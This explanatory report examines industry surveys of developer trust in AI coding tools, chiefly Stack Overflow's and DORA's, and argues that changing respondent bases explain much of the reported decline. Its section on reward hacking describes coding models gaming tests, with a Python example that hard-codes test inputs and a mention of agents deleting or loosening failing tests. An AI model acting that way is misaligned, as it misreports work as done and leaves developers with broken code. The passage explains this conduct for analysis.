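# Developer trust in AI coding tools: what industry surveys measure and whether reward hacking explains the decline

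## What the surveys ask, and how reward hacking enters the question

AI coding tools write, complete or explain computer code on request. Most run on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and code. Some are coding assistants, which suggest code while the developer steers each step. Others are coding agents, which carry out tasks of several steps by themselves, editing files and running commands and tests. Both kinds spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and several companies that serve software developers now regularly survey them about how they use the tools and how good they think the tools are.

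The most widely repeated finding from these surveys is that developers use AI more each year and trust it less. Its best-known statement is a press release from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). Over the same years, AI researchers documented coding models that passed tests without doing the work the tests were meant to check, a behavior known as reward hacking. Linking these findings means asking whether developers' trust in AI coding tools fell between 2023 and 2026 and, if it did, whether reward hacking caused the fall.

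### Four survey programmes

Since 2011, Stack Overflow has run a yearly survey of people who write code, and since 2023 the survey has included questions about AI. The company has a stake in the results. It offers answers written by people, so it gains something when programmers doubt answers written by machines, but its AI partnerships give it an incentive in the other direction. Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, discussed those partnerships and the company's enterprise customers in an interview for McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, where he described AI in software development as widely used but not yet widely trusted.

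DORA is a Google Cloud research programme, more than a decade old, that studies what makes software teams perform well. It surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in 2025 (Salva, 2025, *How are developers using AI?*) and about 3,000 in 2024 (Crouse, 2024, *AI and Platform Engineering Are Transforming DevOps, Finds Google’s DORA Report*). Google sells AI models and tools to the same professionals, and *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) includes an invitation to try one of those products, Gemini Enterprise.

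JetBrains, which makes code editors such as IntelliJ IDEA and PyCharm, also sells AI products. In Gulf News' *90% of developers surveyed now use AI coding agents at work* (2026), a JetBrains executive discusses the company's latest survey ahead of a trade fair where it planned to show JetBrains Air, a system for working with coding agents. GitHub hosts much of the world's source code and sells the Copilot assistant. In *Survey* (Daigle, 2024), its chief operating officer describes GitHub's 2024 survey of 2,000 people on software teams at large companies, 500 in each of four countries. The previous year's survey used a smaller American sample.

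| Survey | Sponsor's commercial interest | Years | Respondents | Recruitment | Question on trust or quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow Developer Survey | Programmers' question site; enterprise customers; AI partnerships | Yearly since 2011, with AI questions since 2023 | About 65,400 (2024); 49,009 (2025); 30,903 (2026) | Volunteers, mainly through its own site, blog and email list | 2024 and 2025: "How much do you trust the accuracy of the output from AI tools", then "as part of your development workflow?" |
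| DORA | Google Cloud sells AI models and tools | Yearly, for more than a decade | About 3,000 (2024); nearly 5,000 (2025) | Technology professionals worldwide | 2025: "how much did you trust the quality of AI-generated output at work?", over the last three months |
| JetBrains Developer Ecosystem Survey | Sells code editors and AI coding products | Yearly since 2017 | 24,534 (2025); 28,945 (2026) | Online advertisements, referrals and its own channels, with weighting | In paraphrase: whether AI solutions are better than the developer's own; which tasks the developer would leave to AI |
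| GitHub survey | Sells Copilot | 2023 and 2024 | 2,000 (2024) | Enterprise software teams in the US, Brazil, India and Germany | In paraphrase: whether AI tools improve code quality |

The last column lists four different things. Stack Overflow's question is about whether the output is accurate. DORA's is about quality, which respondents could take to include how readable the code is or how easy it will be to change later. DORA has also changed what people are rating. Its *Survey Questions* for the report on generative AI asked about trust in the output "from AI-generated code". Its later *Survey Questions* (2025) drops the word "code" and asks about AI output at work. It also lists note taking and calendar management among the uses of AI, so respondents may be rating meeting notes as well as code.

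The answer scales differ as well. Stack Overflow's runs from "highly trust" through a neutral middle to "highly distrust". DORA's runs from "not at all" to "a great deal", with no separate option for active distrust. A developer who trusts the output "a little" would be near the bottom of DORA's scale but might choose anything from the middle upwards on Stack Overflow's.

JetBrains and GitHub measure trust only indirectly. Among JetBrains' results for 2026, @IT's *「JavaScriptを抜いた」 10年かけて首位になった言語は？* (2026) reports how many developers rate AI solutions above their own, and @IT's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」 75％が実感する“雇用の激変* (2026) reports how many would leave a given task, such as writing tests, to AI. Both results bear on trust, but a developer can hand over a task and then check every line of the result. GitHub's quality item records an impression that the code got better, but code can get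 better on average and still need checking.

### Trust, favourability, use and calibration

Reports on the surveys often treat several measurements as a single sentiment. Stack Overflow asks about trust in accuracy, meaning how confident respondents say they are that the output of AI tools is correct. It asks separately about favourability, which is how positive respondents are about using AI tools in development. Use is whether, and how often, a person works with the tools.

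Even the measured rate of use depends heavily on how the question is phrased. The headline figure of 84% in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) combines people who already used AI tools (78.5%) with those who only planned to (5.3%). In 2024, GitHub asked whether respondents had ever used such tools, in or outside work, and more than 97% had. Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) asked whether people currently used them, and 61.8% did. The different populations must explain part of that gap, since GitHub surveyed only enterprise teams, but the difference in wording would produce a gap even within one population. Stack Overflow later changed its question, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Until 2025 it asked about AI tools in the "development process", and in 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents "in your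 role at work" and had respondents tick the kinds they used.

Developers can use AI coding tools heavily and still distrust them. For example, a developer at a payments company might have her coding assistant draft the dull parts of a program every day, read each line, correct perhaps a third of them, and still finish sooner than she would alone. In the 2025 questionnaire, she could tick daily use, a favourable stance and "somewhat distrust" without contradicting herself. She uses the tool because checking its drafts takes her little time, and she checks them because she does not expect them to be right.

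The published totals imply that many daily users of AI tools did not say they trusted them. In 2025, 47.1% of Stack Overflow's respondents used AI tools daily and 32.7% trusted their accuracy, highly or somewhat. Even if everyone who trusted the output was also a daily user, about 14 in every 100 respondents used the tools daily without saying they trusted them. The same subtraction for favourability, at 59.7%, leaves 27 in 100 who viewed the tools favourably without saying they trusted them. These are minimums, and the true figures are probably higher. In a smaller, later survey, Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 38% of daily users and 47% of weekly users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI.

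We can't tell from these numbers whether the distrust is deserved. Trust is calibrated when it is high where a tool is reliable and low where it is not. Suppose an assistant gets short, common functions right nineteen times in twenty, but gets changes that run through a large codebase right only about half the time. A developer who accepts the short functions after a glance and checks the large changes line by line has calibrated trust, but she has no obvious answer to a survey question about AI tools in general. To measure calibration, a researcher would need to compare her answer with the tool's error rate on her own tasks.

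A fall in average trust is not necessarily bad news, because it could also happen if people who expected too much in 2023 had since learned where the tools fail. In 2026, Stack Overflow partly addressed this by asking about trust under specific conditions. According to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026), almost half of respondents trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, and 6.6% would trust it with important decisions. These questions are closer to how developers seem to work, but they don't show whether developers verify in the right places.

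### Who answers

The base of a survey question is the group of respondents whose answers make up its percentages. In 2024, 60,907 people answered Stack Overflow's question about using AI tools, but only 37,302 answered the one about trust. About 37,600 people (61.8% of 60,907) said they currently used AI tools, which is very close to the number who answered the trust question, so that year's trust figures appear to describe users alone. In 2025 the two questions had nearly equal counts, 33,662 and 33,244, so the trust figures for the two years have different bases.

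All the yearly surveys are repeated cross-sections. Each edition surveys a new set of people, so the results show group averages and cannot show whether individuals changed their minds. If the share who trust AI drops by ten points, some developers may have lost trust, or developers with less trust may make up more of the sample. Stack Overflow's survey lost more than half its respondents in two years, so its mix of people may have changed. The 2024 counts imply a total of about 65,400, ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports 49,009 responses for 2025, and Libnanews reports 30,903 valid responses for 2026.

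The Stack Overflow survey, at least, also has a self-selected sample rather than a random sample of all developers. Our World in Data points out that frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. That could bias the answers about AI in either direction, because people who still go to a website for programming answers may be the ones AI has impressed least, or they may be keen on tools of every kind.

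JetBrains makes the most elaborate attempt to correct for this, and its *Methodology* (2025) describes the steps. The company starts with people recruited through advertisements and referrals, because it considers these channels less skewed towards its own customers. It weights their answers so that each region counts in proportion to its estimated number of professional developers, and fixes the share of students and unemployed respondents at 17%. It then adds people from its own channels and solves a system of more than thirty equations and inequalities. This keeps the combined sample in line with the first group on the shares who use each of some thirty programming languages, currently use JetBrains products, or have never heard of the company. Finally, it cuts the share of JetBrains users by a tenth, though it still expects some bias to remain. Weighting can correct only for the traits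 in the equations, and JetBrains does not list attitude to AI among them. The 2025 survey also had 585 questions and showed each respondent only a selection, so the group answering can change from one question to the next.

### Reward hacking and test gaming

Companies usually train coding models partly through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and training adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For code, the score often comes from tests, which are short programs that run the code on a few chosen inputs and compare each result with the right answer. Tests are cheap to run and need no human judge, but they cover only a small fraction of the inputs the code will receive in use.

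Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the measure that trains or tests a model without achieving what the measure's designers were after. Test gaming is reward hacking in code, where the model makes the tests pass without solving the task. Say the task is to write a function that turns a written date into the standard numerical form, and the tests try three dates. A model could produce this:

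```python
def parse_date(text):
    if text == "3 March 2024":
        return "2024-03-03"
    if text == "14 July 2023":
        return "2023-07-14"
    if text == "1 January 2025":
        return "2025-01-01"
```

The function passes all three tests but returns nothing for "4 March 2024", because it only matches the three strings in the tests. A real solution would split the text into day, month and year and convert each part. If training scores only the test results, both functions get the same score, and whichever is easier for the model to produce becomes more common. Any reviewer could catch this example, but the same trick is harder to spot when the fixed answers sit inside a few hundred lines of code that otherwise works. An agent with permission to edit files can also delete the failing test or loosen it.

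Unlike reward hacking, ordinary error comes from misunderstanding, missing context or lack of ability, and the model exploits nothing. For example, a date function might read 03/04/2024 as 3 April for a company that writes the month first. The function is written to handle every date, but it gets many of them wrong. To a developer who finds a bad date on an invoice, the two faults look much alike at first, because in both cases the code ran, the tests passed and the result was wrong. She has to read the function, and probably the tests, to find out which it is.

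Test gaming can lower a survey's trust figure only if models do it in everyday work as well as in training exercises, and developers see the results often enough to trust AI tools in general less. Their exposure depends on the kind of tool. When an assistant completes a line as the developer types, there is usually no test to game. An agent told to get the tests passing has tests to game and the means to do it. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 30.9% of respondents used agents at work at any frequency.

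The questionnaires were not designed to distinguish reward hacking from ordinary mistakes. Stack Overflow's 2025 list of frustrations included "almost right, but not quite" and time-consuming debugging, but had no option for code that passes its tests by a trick. A developer who had just found the three hard-coded dates in her program would most likely have ticked "almost right", and so would her colleague whose program swapped months and days.

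## Stack Overflow's trust question, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Stack Overflow began asking developers how much they trusted the accuracy of AI tools' output. About 42% said they trusted it in 2023, 43% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. The group of respondents also changed between 2024 and 2025, and that change accounts for at least a third of the fall in trust.

| Answer (% of those answering) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
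|---|---|---|---|
| Highly trust | 3 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Somewhat trust | 39 | 40.3 | 29.6 |
| Neither trust nor distrust | 31 | 26.6 | 21.6 |
| Somewhat distrust | about 21 | 22.5 | 26.1 |
| Highly distrust | 6 | 7.9 | 19.6 |
| **Trust, total** | 42 | 43.0 | 32.7 |
| **Distrust, total** | 27 | 30.4 | 45.7 |
| Who answered | Users of AI tools and people planning to use them | Current users | Users and non-users |

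Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025) lists only four answers to the trust question, which add up to 78.4%. The raw answers still include "Neither trust nor distrust", which the remaining 21.6% chose.

"Highly trust" stayed at about 3% throughout. Between 2024 and 2025, "somewhat trust" fell 10.7 points and "highly distrust" rose 11.7, while the two answers between them moved by about five points or less. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger changes, because with more than 33,000 answers each year, a random sample would give shares accurate to about half a point. A more likely problem is that the surveys reached different kinds of people.

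### Three years, three groups of respondents

In 2023 the trust figures covered both people who used AI tools and people who planned to. Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023) reported that 44% of developers used the tools and 26% planned to. Roughly 37% of this combined group had therefore not started using the tools for development, so their answers about accuracy reflected expectations more than experience.

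The 2024 trust figures appear to cover only current users. The response counts Stack Overflow published support this, both overall and within each category of respondent.

| Group, 2024 | Answered the question on use | Current users among them | Answered the trust question | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional developers | 46,049 | about 29,100 | 28,829 | 41.6% | 31.2% |
| Learning to code | 6,781 | about 4,270 | 4,215 | 49.1% | 27.5% |
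| Other coders | 8,077 | about 4,300 | 4,258 | 47.4% | 27.8% |
| All | 60,907 | about 37,600 | 37,302 | 43.0% | 30.4% |

If planners had answered too, the total would have been near 46,000, almost exactly the number who answered the 2024 favourability question (45,873). Planners therefore seem to have seen the favourability question that year but not the trust question.

Of the 33,662 people who answered the question about use in 2025, 78.5%, or about 26,400, used AI tools. Even if all of them also answered the trust question, about 6,800 of its 33,244 answers, or one in five, must have come from people who did not use AI tools. The 2024 figures did not include non-users, and the 2023 figures did not include the most reluctant of them.

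Non-users probably lower average trust. In 2025, 5.3% of respondents planned to start using AI tools soon and 16.2% had no plan to. Some of the 16.2% presumably work for employers that ban the tools, or write code that the tools handle badly, but many will have decided against AI because they don't think its output is good enough. Including non-users is reasonable if the aim is to describe all developers, but it means the ten-point fall combines the change among users from 2024 to 2025 with the difference between users and all respondents.

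A survey can change who answers a question without changing the question's wording. Stack Overflow now drafts its questionnaire in a public code repository, where it asks anyone proposing a change to a recurring question to explain how it affects comparison between years. A substantially different question should get a new identifier. But a separate file controls the survey's order and branching, including who sees which question. Someone could edit that file to show the trust question to non-users without changing the question or its identifier. The repository dates from after the 2025 survey, so its rules for changing questions did not apply to that year's change, and it isn't clear they would have caught it.

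### How far trust fell among users

The published totals are enough to put limits on the fall among people who used the tools. Suppose that no non-user in 2025 expressed any trust. Then all of the 32.7% who trusted AI output were users, and users were 78.5% of respondents:

32.7 ÷ 78.5 = 41.7%

Any trust among non-users would lower this, so 41.7% is a ceiling. The floor comes from figures that Stack Overflow released in March 2026, which broke down the 2025 answers by how often people used AI. Of daily users, 49% trusted it, and of weekly users, 30%. Daily users were 47.1% of respondents and weekly users 17.7%, so these two groups alone supply

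0.471 × 49 + 0.177 × 30 = 28.4

of the 32.7 points. If people who used AI monthly or less often had no trust in it at all, trust among users would be 28.4 ÷ 78.5, or about 36%.

Trust among users in 2025 was therefore between 36% and 42%, down from 43% in 2024. That is a fall of one to seven points, compared with the headline fall of ten. The top of the range is improbable because infrequent users would have to trust AI slightly more than weekly users do, even though weekly users trust it much less than daily users do. If infrequent users trusted it half as often as weekly users, about 39% of all users would have trusted it, and roughly one in ten non-users would have expressed trust as well. A fall of about four points seems a fair central guess.

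Distrust is harder to pin down. Take the 2024 users' answers, scale them to the 78.5% of respondents who used AI in 2025, and then add the non-users as a solid block of distrust:

| Answer | 2024 users' answers, scaled to 78.5% | With 21.5% non-users, all distrustful | Actual 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 33.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 |
| Neither | 20.9 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| Distrust | 23.9 | 45.4 | 45.7 |

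The invented column comes within about a point of the real one on every row. This does not show that users' opinions stayed the same, because some non-users must have ticked "neither" and a few probably ticked "trust". If 80% of non-users expressed distrust, which still seems high, distrust among users would have been about 36%, up from 30.4% the year before. That would be a real increase, but much smaller than the jump from 31% to 46% reported in Stack Overflow's (2025) press release.

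The same reasoning applies to "highly distrust", which 19.6% of respondents chose in 2025. If 7.9% of users had still chosen it, they would account for 6.2 of the 19.6 points, and 62% of non-users would have had to choose it to supply the other 13.4. That is possible, since three-quarters of non-users had no plan to start using AI tools, but the figure is high enough to suggest that strong distrust grew among users too.

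Any remaining fall in trust among users could have happened without anyone losing trust. The share of respondents using AI tools rose from 61.8% to 78.5% in a year, and late adopters are often less keen on a tool than early ones. If the original 61.8% still trusted AI at the 2024 rate of 43%, and the newcomers trusted it at 25%, the average for all users would be about 39%, the same as the central guess above, even though nobody had changed their mind. The counts are consistent with both this explanation and one in which established users grew more doubtful.

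Anyone could narrow these limits by counting the trust answers of only the 2025 respondents who used AI. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow publishes each respondent's answers, and it uses them to calculate its own yearly share of professional developers using AI. Stack Overflow's press release and blog compare the 2025 total with the 2024 total as if the same kind of people had answered.

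### Favourability

Stack Overflow's favourability question shows a similar drop in 2025 and has much the same problem.

| Stance (% of those answering) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Very favourable | 23.6 | 22.9 |
| Favourable | 48.3 | 36.8 |
| Indifferent | 18.7 | 17.6 |
| Unsure | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Unfavourable | 5.2 | 10.8 |
| Very unfavourable | 1.2 | 9.6 |
| **Favourable, total** | 71.9 | 59.7 |

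The 2024 base was users and planners, who made up 83.8% of respondents in 2025. If the 2025 question went to everyone, as the trust question did, and if people with no plan to use AI were never favourable towards it, then favourability among users and planners was

59.7 ÷ 83.8 = 71%

which is less than a point below 2024. Should one in ten of the refusers have been favourable after all, the figure would be about 69%. Either way most of the twelve-point drop disappears.

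The eightfold rise in "very unfavourable" answers seems to come from the addition of people who reject the tools outright. If people who used AI or planned to had chosen that answer as rarely as in 2024, about half of those with no plans to use AI choosing it would be enough to produce 9.6%. The milder "unfavourable" answers are harder to explain this way. If views had not changed among people who used AI or planned to, about 93% of the others would have to be unfavourable to reach the 2025 total of 20.4%, leaving almost nobody who was indifferent or had no say in whether to use AI. So views probably also worsened somewhat among people who used AI or planned to.

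Favourability also fell from 77% in 2023 to 72% in 2024, and the change of base in 2025 can't have caused that. Stack Overflow suggested that disappointing results from using the tools might explain the drop. This is consistent with the make-up of the group, since planners fell from about 37% of users and planners in 2023 to 18% in 2024, and people lose some enthusiasm once they have to work with a tool. Trust in accuracy did not fall with favourability. It went from 42% to 43% over the same period, the only pair of years without an influx of non-users.

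### Two headlines and a reversed sentence

News reports give two versions of the 2025 fall in trust. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) reports a fall from 43% to 33%, which matches the published totals. TechSpot's *Developers increasingly embrace AI tools* (2025) reports a fall from 40% to 29%. Stack Overflow itself published the second pair in *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), a blog post that it ran in July and again in December. It gave 40% for "previous years" and 29% for 2025 without explaining how it reached either number. Prashanth Chandrasekar, the chief executive, gave similar figures of about 40% and about 30% in his interview with McKinsey.

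The 40% and 29% figures most likely come from the "somewhat trust" row alone, which stood at 40.3% in 2024 and 29.6% in 2025, with the decimals dropped. If so, the headline leaves out the 3% who trusted AI highly. The figures may instead describe a subgroup, such as professional developers. Both versions show a fall of ten or eleven points, and both have the same weakness, because they compare users in 2024 with everybody in 2025. A reader who combined 43% from one article with 29% from another would get a fall of fourteen points that appears nowhere in the data.

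A worse error concerns complex tasks. Stack Overflow asks developers how well their AI tools handle such tasks, which should partly determine how much they trust the tools. In the AI section of its 2025 results, the company wrote that 35% of professional developers in 2024 had thought the tools struggled with complex tasks, and that the number had dropped to 29%. Taken literally, this would mean that developers' opinion of AI on complex tasks improved in the year their trust fell most.

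The 2024 figures show that the sentence is backwards. That year, 2.9% of professionals rated the tools very good at complex tasks and 31.5% rated them "good, but not great", which add up to 35% if each is rounded first. Another 44.8% rated them bad or very poor. The share of professionals with a good opinion of the tools therefore fell from 35% to 29%.

The corrected comparison is still inexact because the 2025 question had six possible answers and the 2024 question had five, and an extra answer takes respondents away from all the others. If non-users also saw the 2025 question, the change of base affects this comparison too. According to the July blog post, 80% of developers were using AI tools, so in that case 29% of all respondents would be about 36% of users, which is no lower than the 2024 share. The published results therefore don't establish a decline among people who gave the tools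 complex tasks.

### Experience, country and frequency of use

Some groups of developers trust AI more than others, so the overall average depends on who replies. In 2024, 49.1% of people learning to code trusted AI output, compared with 41.6% of professionals. TechRadar's *Developers are finding it hard to trust AI* (2025) reports that 6.1% of beginners and 2.5% of experienced developers highly trusted AI in 2025.

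Beginners may trust AI more because they are naive or because they ask for simpler things. A student who wants a loop that sorts a list of names will usually get a correct one, while an engineer who wants a change to a fifteen-year-old billing system often won't, so both may be judging fairly. The gap in high distrust is narrow, though. In Stack Overflow's breakdown, 20% of the most experienced developers highly distrusted AI, compared with 19.6% of all respondents. Most respondents have coded for more than ten years, so the average largely reflects experienced developers.

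Changes in the number of learners could not have moved the overall trust figure by much. Learners gave 11% of the 2024 answers on trust, and without them the figure that year would have been 42.3% instead of 43.0%.

Country makes a bigger difference. In its 2025 press release Stack Overflow gave trust figures for the ten countries with the most respondents:

| Country | Trust AI output, 2025 |
|---|---|
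| India | 56% |
| Ukraine | 41% |
| Italy | 31% |
| Netherlands | 28% |
| United States | 28% |
| Poland | 26% |
| Canada | 25% |
| France | 25% |
| United Kingdom | 23% |
| Germany | 22% |

Developers in India were about two and a half times as likely as those in Germany to say they trusted AI. The survey doesn't explain why, but the gap may reflect different kinds of work, younger developers, or different habits in answering questions on a scale from trust to distrust. Indian respondents were only 7.2% of the sample, so removing all of them would lower the overall figure by no more than about two points. A shift in the mix of countries could therefore explain part of a small fall among users, but not a ten-point fall by itself.

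Among people who use AI, trust differs most by frequency of use, at 49% for daily users and 30% for weekly users. Daily users may have learned which jobs AI does well and how to phrase a request, so they see fewer failures. Or people who already trusted AI may have chosen to use it daily, while those who ran into too many mistakes cut back to once a week. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but a survey that questions each person only once can't separate them. Only the first implies that trust should rise as use spreads.

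The pattern casts some doubt on the popular idea that developers grow disillusioned with AI as they use it more. About 44% of people who used AI at least weekly in 2025 trusted it, roughly the same share as among all users in 2024. The two groups aren't quite comparable, because the 2024 group included occasional users, who presumably trusted AI less than regular users did.

The smaller Stack Overflow survey in which weekly users named distrust as a barrier more often than daily users did is consistent with this. Stack Overflow ran it with OpenAI, which has a stake in the subject. Of the roughly 900 respondents, 64% used AI for learning, compared with 37% in the 2024 annual survey and 44% in 2025, though the comparison is loose because the surveys differed in size and recruitment.

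### Use of coding agents

Coding agents have the most opportunity to game tests, and Stack Overflow first asked about them in 2025. In that survey, 30.9% of respondents used agents at work, with 14.1% using them daily, 9.0% weekly and 7.8% monthly or less often. Another 13.8% used AI only for suggestions and autocompletion, 17.4% planned to start using agents, and 37.9% did not plan to.

When trust fell in 2025, about one respondent in seven used agents every day. The survey ran from 29 May to 23 June, according to ADTmag, when several well-known coding agents were only months old. Agent users alone could account for a 10-point fall in trust only if about a third of them had stopped trusting AI and no one had started. The trust question also asks about AI tools in general, so agent users' answers reflect their experience with chatbots and autocompletion as well as agents.

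Agent users' opinions of the agents depended on what Stack Overflow asked about. The shares who agreed with each statement, strongly or somewhat, were:

| Agents have… | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| reduced the time spent on specific tasks | 70% | 12% |
| increased my productivity | 69% | 11% |
| automated repetitive tasks for me | 64% | 13% |
| sped up my learning about new technologies or codebases | 63% | 16% |
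| helped me solve complex problems | 49% | 26% |
| improved the quality of my code | 38% | 30% |
| improved collaboration within my team | 17% | 42% |

In the 2025 survey, agent users were nearly twice as likely to say agents increased productivity as to say they improved code quality. The code-quality question is the closest the survey comes to measuring how good agents' work is, as opposed to how fast, and opinion on it was almost evenly split, with a third of agent users neutral. If agents often passed tests by tricks and developers noticed, the result could be low ratings for code quality. But ordinary mistakes would also lower the ratings, as would correct code that is hard to maintain.

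The blog post also incorrectly reports that agents changed the working habits of 52% of developers in the 2025 survey. The question was whether "AI tools or AI agents" had changed how people completed development work, so the 52% includes people whose habits changed because of a chatbot.

### The 2026 survey

Stack Overflow opened its 2026 survey on 23 June with *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open for human developers only* (2026), closed it on 5 August and published the results on 6 October. The survey grew from 62 questions to 103. It has a new section on knowledge, trust and context, according to ITmedia's Japanese report on the results, *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感* (2026).

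Almost half of the survey's respondents trust AI when they can verify its work, and 6.6% trust it for important decisions. In the same survey, 78.7% called it important or very important that AI-generated code and technical answers cite their sources. ITmedia describes these results as more nuanced than the rising use and falling trust in earlier surveys. In TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, Chandrasekar called developers' skepticism a "critical safeguard" as agents become more autonomous.

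The 2026 figure of "almost half" does not show that trust recovered from the earlier 43% and 33%, because the two kinds of figure measure different things. The earlier question asked for an overall rating on a five-point scale, while the 2026 result is about trusting AI when its work can be verified. A developer who answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025 because she reads every line the assistant writes could agree with the 2026 statement without changing her mind. That statement comes close to describing work that doesn't rely on trust, since a person who has checked an answer no longer needs much confidence in whoever gave it.

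The 6.6% figure has the opposite problem. A developer can think AI is accurate enough for everyday code and still want a human to decide whether to move a hospital's records to a new database, perhaps because someone must be accountable or because the decision requires knowledge of the organisation that no tool has. The low figure is therefore poor evidence that trust in accuracy has continued to fall.

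The 2026 figures also cover a different group of people. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow stopped asking respondents that year whether they were developers by profession, so for 2026 the site counts people who create code as a primary part of their job. The share who used no AI tools fell from 21.5% in 2025 to 17.2% in 2026, but the question is now about use at work, so the drop may not reflect a four-point rise in AI use. For example, a student who used a chatbot for coursework could have counted it in 2025 but not in 2026.

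Agent use can't be compared from year to year either. TechRadar reports that 65.9% of respondents in 2026 used AI assistants or agents, a category that combines the 2025 survey's agent users with people who only used autocompletion. In a separate question about what they turn to first with a technical problem, 70% chose AI agents, according to ITmedia. Because this is higher than the share who used assistants and agents combined, many respondents were probably counting chatbots as agents, unless the two questions went to different groups. Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) puts use of general-purpose chatbots at 62% and reports that 31% of daily AI users spent at least four hours a day with the tools. Developers were clearly heavily exposed to AI failures of every kind by then, but it is much less clear how much of that exposure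 came from agents running tests.

### A shrinking sample

About 89,000 people took the survey in 2023. The sample shrank by roughly a quarter in each of the next two years and by more than a third in 2026, to 30,903.

Up to 2025, the number of answers to the AI questions fell more steeply than the number of respondents. In 2024, 93% of respondents answered the question about AI use, but in 2025 only 69% did, so the number of answers fell by 45% while the number of respondents fell by 25%. For professional developers, the yearly counts behind Our World in Data's AI-use figures up to 2025 range from 26,004 to 67,237. The 2024 count was 46,049, so the largest must be from 2023 and the smallest from 2025, a drop of 61% in two years.

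About 15,000 people started the 2025 survey but did not answer whether they used AI tools. Stack Overflow had added 15 questions on AI that year. People tired of hearing about AI may have quit when they reached the AI questions, which would make trust look higher than it was. But people with a grievance about AI may have been more willing to continue, which would make trust look lower. The survey had 103 questions, and Stack Overflow described it as long when inviting people to take part, so its length may also have led people to quit.

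The decline in visitors to the site could matter more, because Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own channels. In 2025 a quarter of respondents visited the site daily or almost daily, and 82% visited at least a few times a month. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports 3,862 new questions in December 2025, 78% fewer than a year earlier, compared with more than 200,000 a month in early 2014. Techzine attributes the decline partly to developers asking AI assistants inside their code editors and partly to moderation that many users found hostile. Stack Overflow objects that the number of questions is a poor measure of the site's use. People can read old answers without posting, but fewer people now have a reason to visit, so fewer will see the survey invitation.

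A simple example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 430 of 1,000 developers trust AI, the 2024 proportion, and a third of those 430 are so satisfied with their assistants that they stop visiting Stack Overflow and never see the next survey. If everyone else stays, that survey reaches 857 people, of whom 287 trust AI. That is 33%, almost exactly the 2025 result, even though no one has changed their mind.

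The real departures surely followed a less simple pattern. The share of respondents using AI rose by nearly 17 points between 2024 and 2025, which would be surprising if AI's keenest users had been leaving in large numbers, though adoption was growing so fast everywhere that it could have hidden such a loss. People who left over the moderation may have had no particular view of AI. The developers who stay could include many who use the site to check their AI assistant's answers. In 2025, about 35% of respondents said that at least some of their visits came from problems with AI tools.

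## DORA's trust question and its estimates of what AI adoption does

Google Cloud's DORA programme also asked about trust in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, 39.2% of its respondents reported little or no trust in the quality of AI-generated code. In 2025, 30% reported little or no trust in the quality of AI-generated output. These figures suggest that trust rose among DORA's respondents while it fell among Stack Overflow's, but DORA changed the question between the two surveys, and the mix of respondents probably changed too.

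DORA stands for DevOps Research and Assessment. DevOps is the practice of having the people who write software work closely with the people who run it, so that they can release changes often without breaking things. In the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), Gene Kim says the programme grew out of research he did in 2013 with Nicole Forsgren and Jez Humble, and that it moved to Google Cloud in 2018. DORA mainly studies software delivery, meaning how quickly a team gets changes to its users and how often those changes go wrong. Its 2023 report treated AI as one technical practice among many, and AI first got its own chapters in the 2024 report.

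Each year DORA surveys people around the world in technical and adjacent roles and interviews some developers at length. The 2025 respondents included product managers, reliability engineers, quality assurance staff and security staff (Crouse, 2025, *Google DORA Research*). Most questions are about the respondent's last three months at work or the main application they work on, so they suit people who build software for an employer, whereas Stack Overflow also surveys students and hobbyists.

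### The answers in 2024 and 2025

| Trust in quality (% of those answering) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 11.9 | 7 |
| A little | 27.3 | 23 |
| Somewhat | no figure published | 46 |
| A lot | no figure published | 20 |
| A great deal | no figure published | 4 |
| **Little or none** | 39.2 | 30 |
| **Somewhat or more** | about 61 | 70 |

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024) gives numbers for the two lowest answers and shows the other three only in a chart without labels. The 2025 distribution appears to be the latest. DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI tools still uses the 2025 survey for the share of professionals who work with AI, according to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026).

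The improvement is too large to be sampling error, since random samples of DORA's size would give shares accurate to within about two points.

Some press coverage reported the improvement as a decline. TechTarget (2025) compared the 70% who trusted AI output in 2025 with 87.9% in 2024, but the 87.9% includes people who trusted it only "a little" and the 70% does not. Counting them in both years gives a rise from 87.9% to 93%. DORA's wording makes this mistake easy, because it described the 87.9% as having "some level of trust" and the 70% as having "some degree of confidence". The subheading of Crouse's article on the 2024 survey instead understated trust by saying that 39.2% of respondents did not trust AI, although more than two-thirds of those people trusted it a little.

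The wording of the question also changed. The 2024 version, which appears in the questionnaire for DORA's *Impact of Generative AI in Software Development* (2025), a report that extends the 2024 findings, was limited to "development work" and offered "I don't know or NA" as an answer. The 2025 version dropped the word "code", covered work in general, and removed the "I don't know or NA" option. A product manager who never touched code could choose "NA" in 2024 but had to pick a level of trust or skip the question in 2025. The published 2024 shares seem to exclude people who chose "NA", since "not at all" and "some level of trust" add up to 99.8%.

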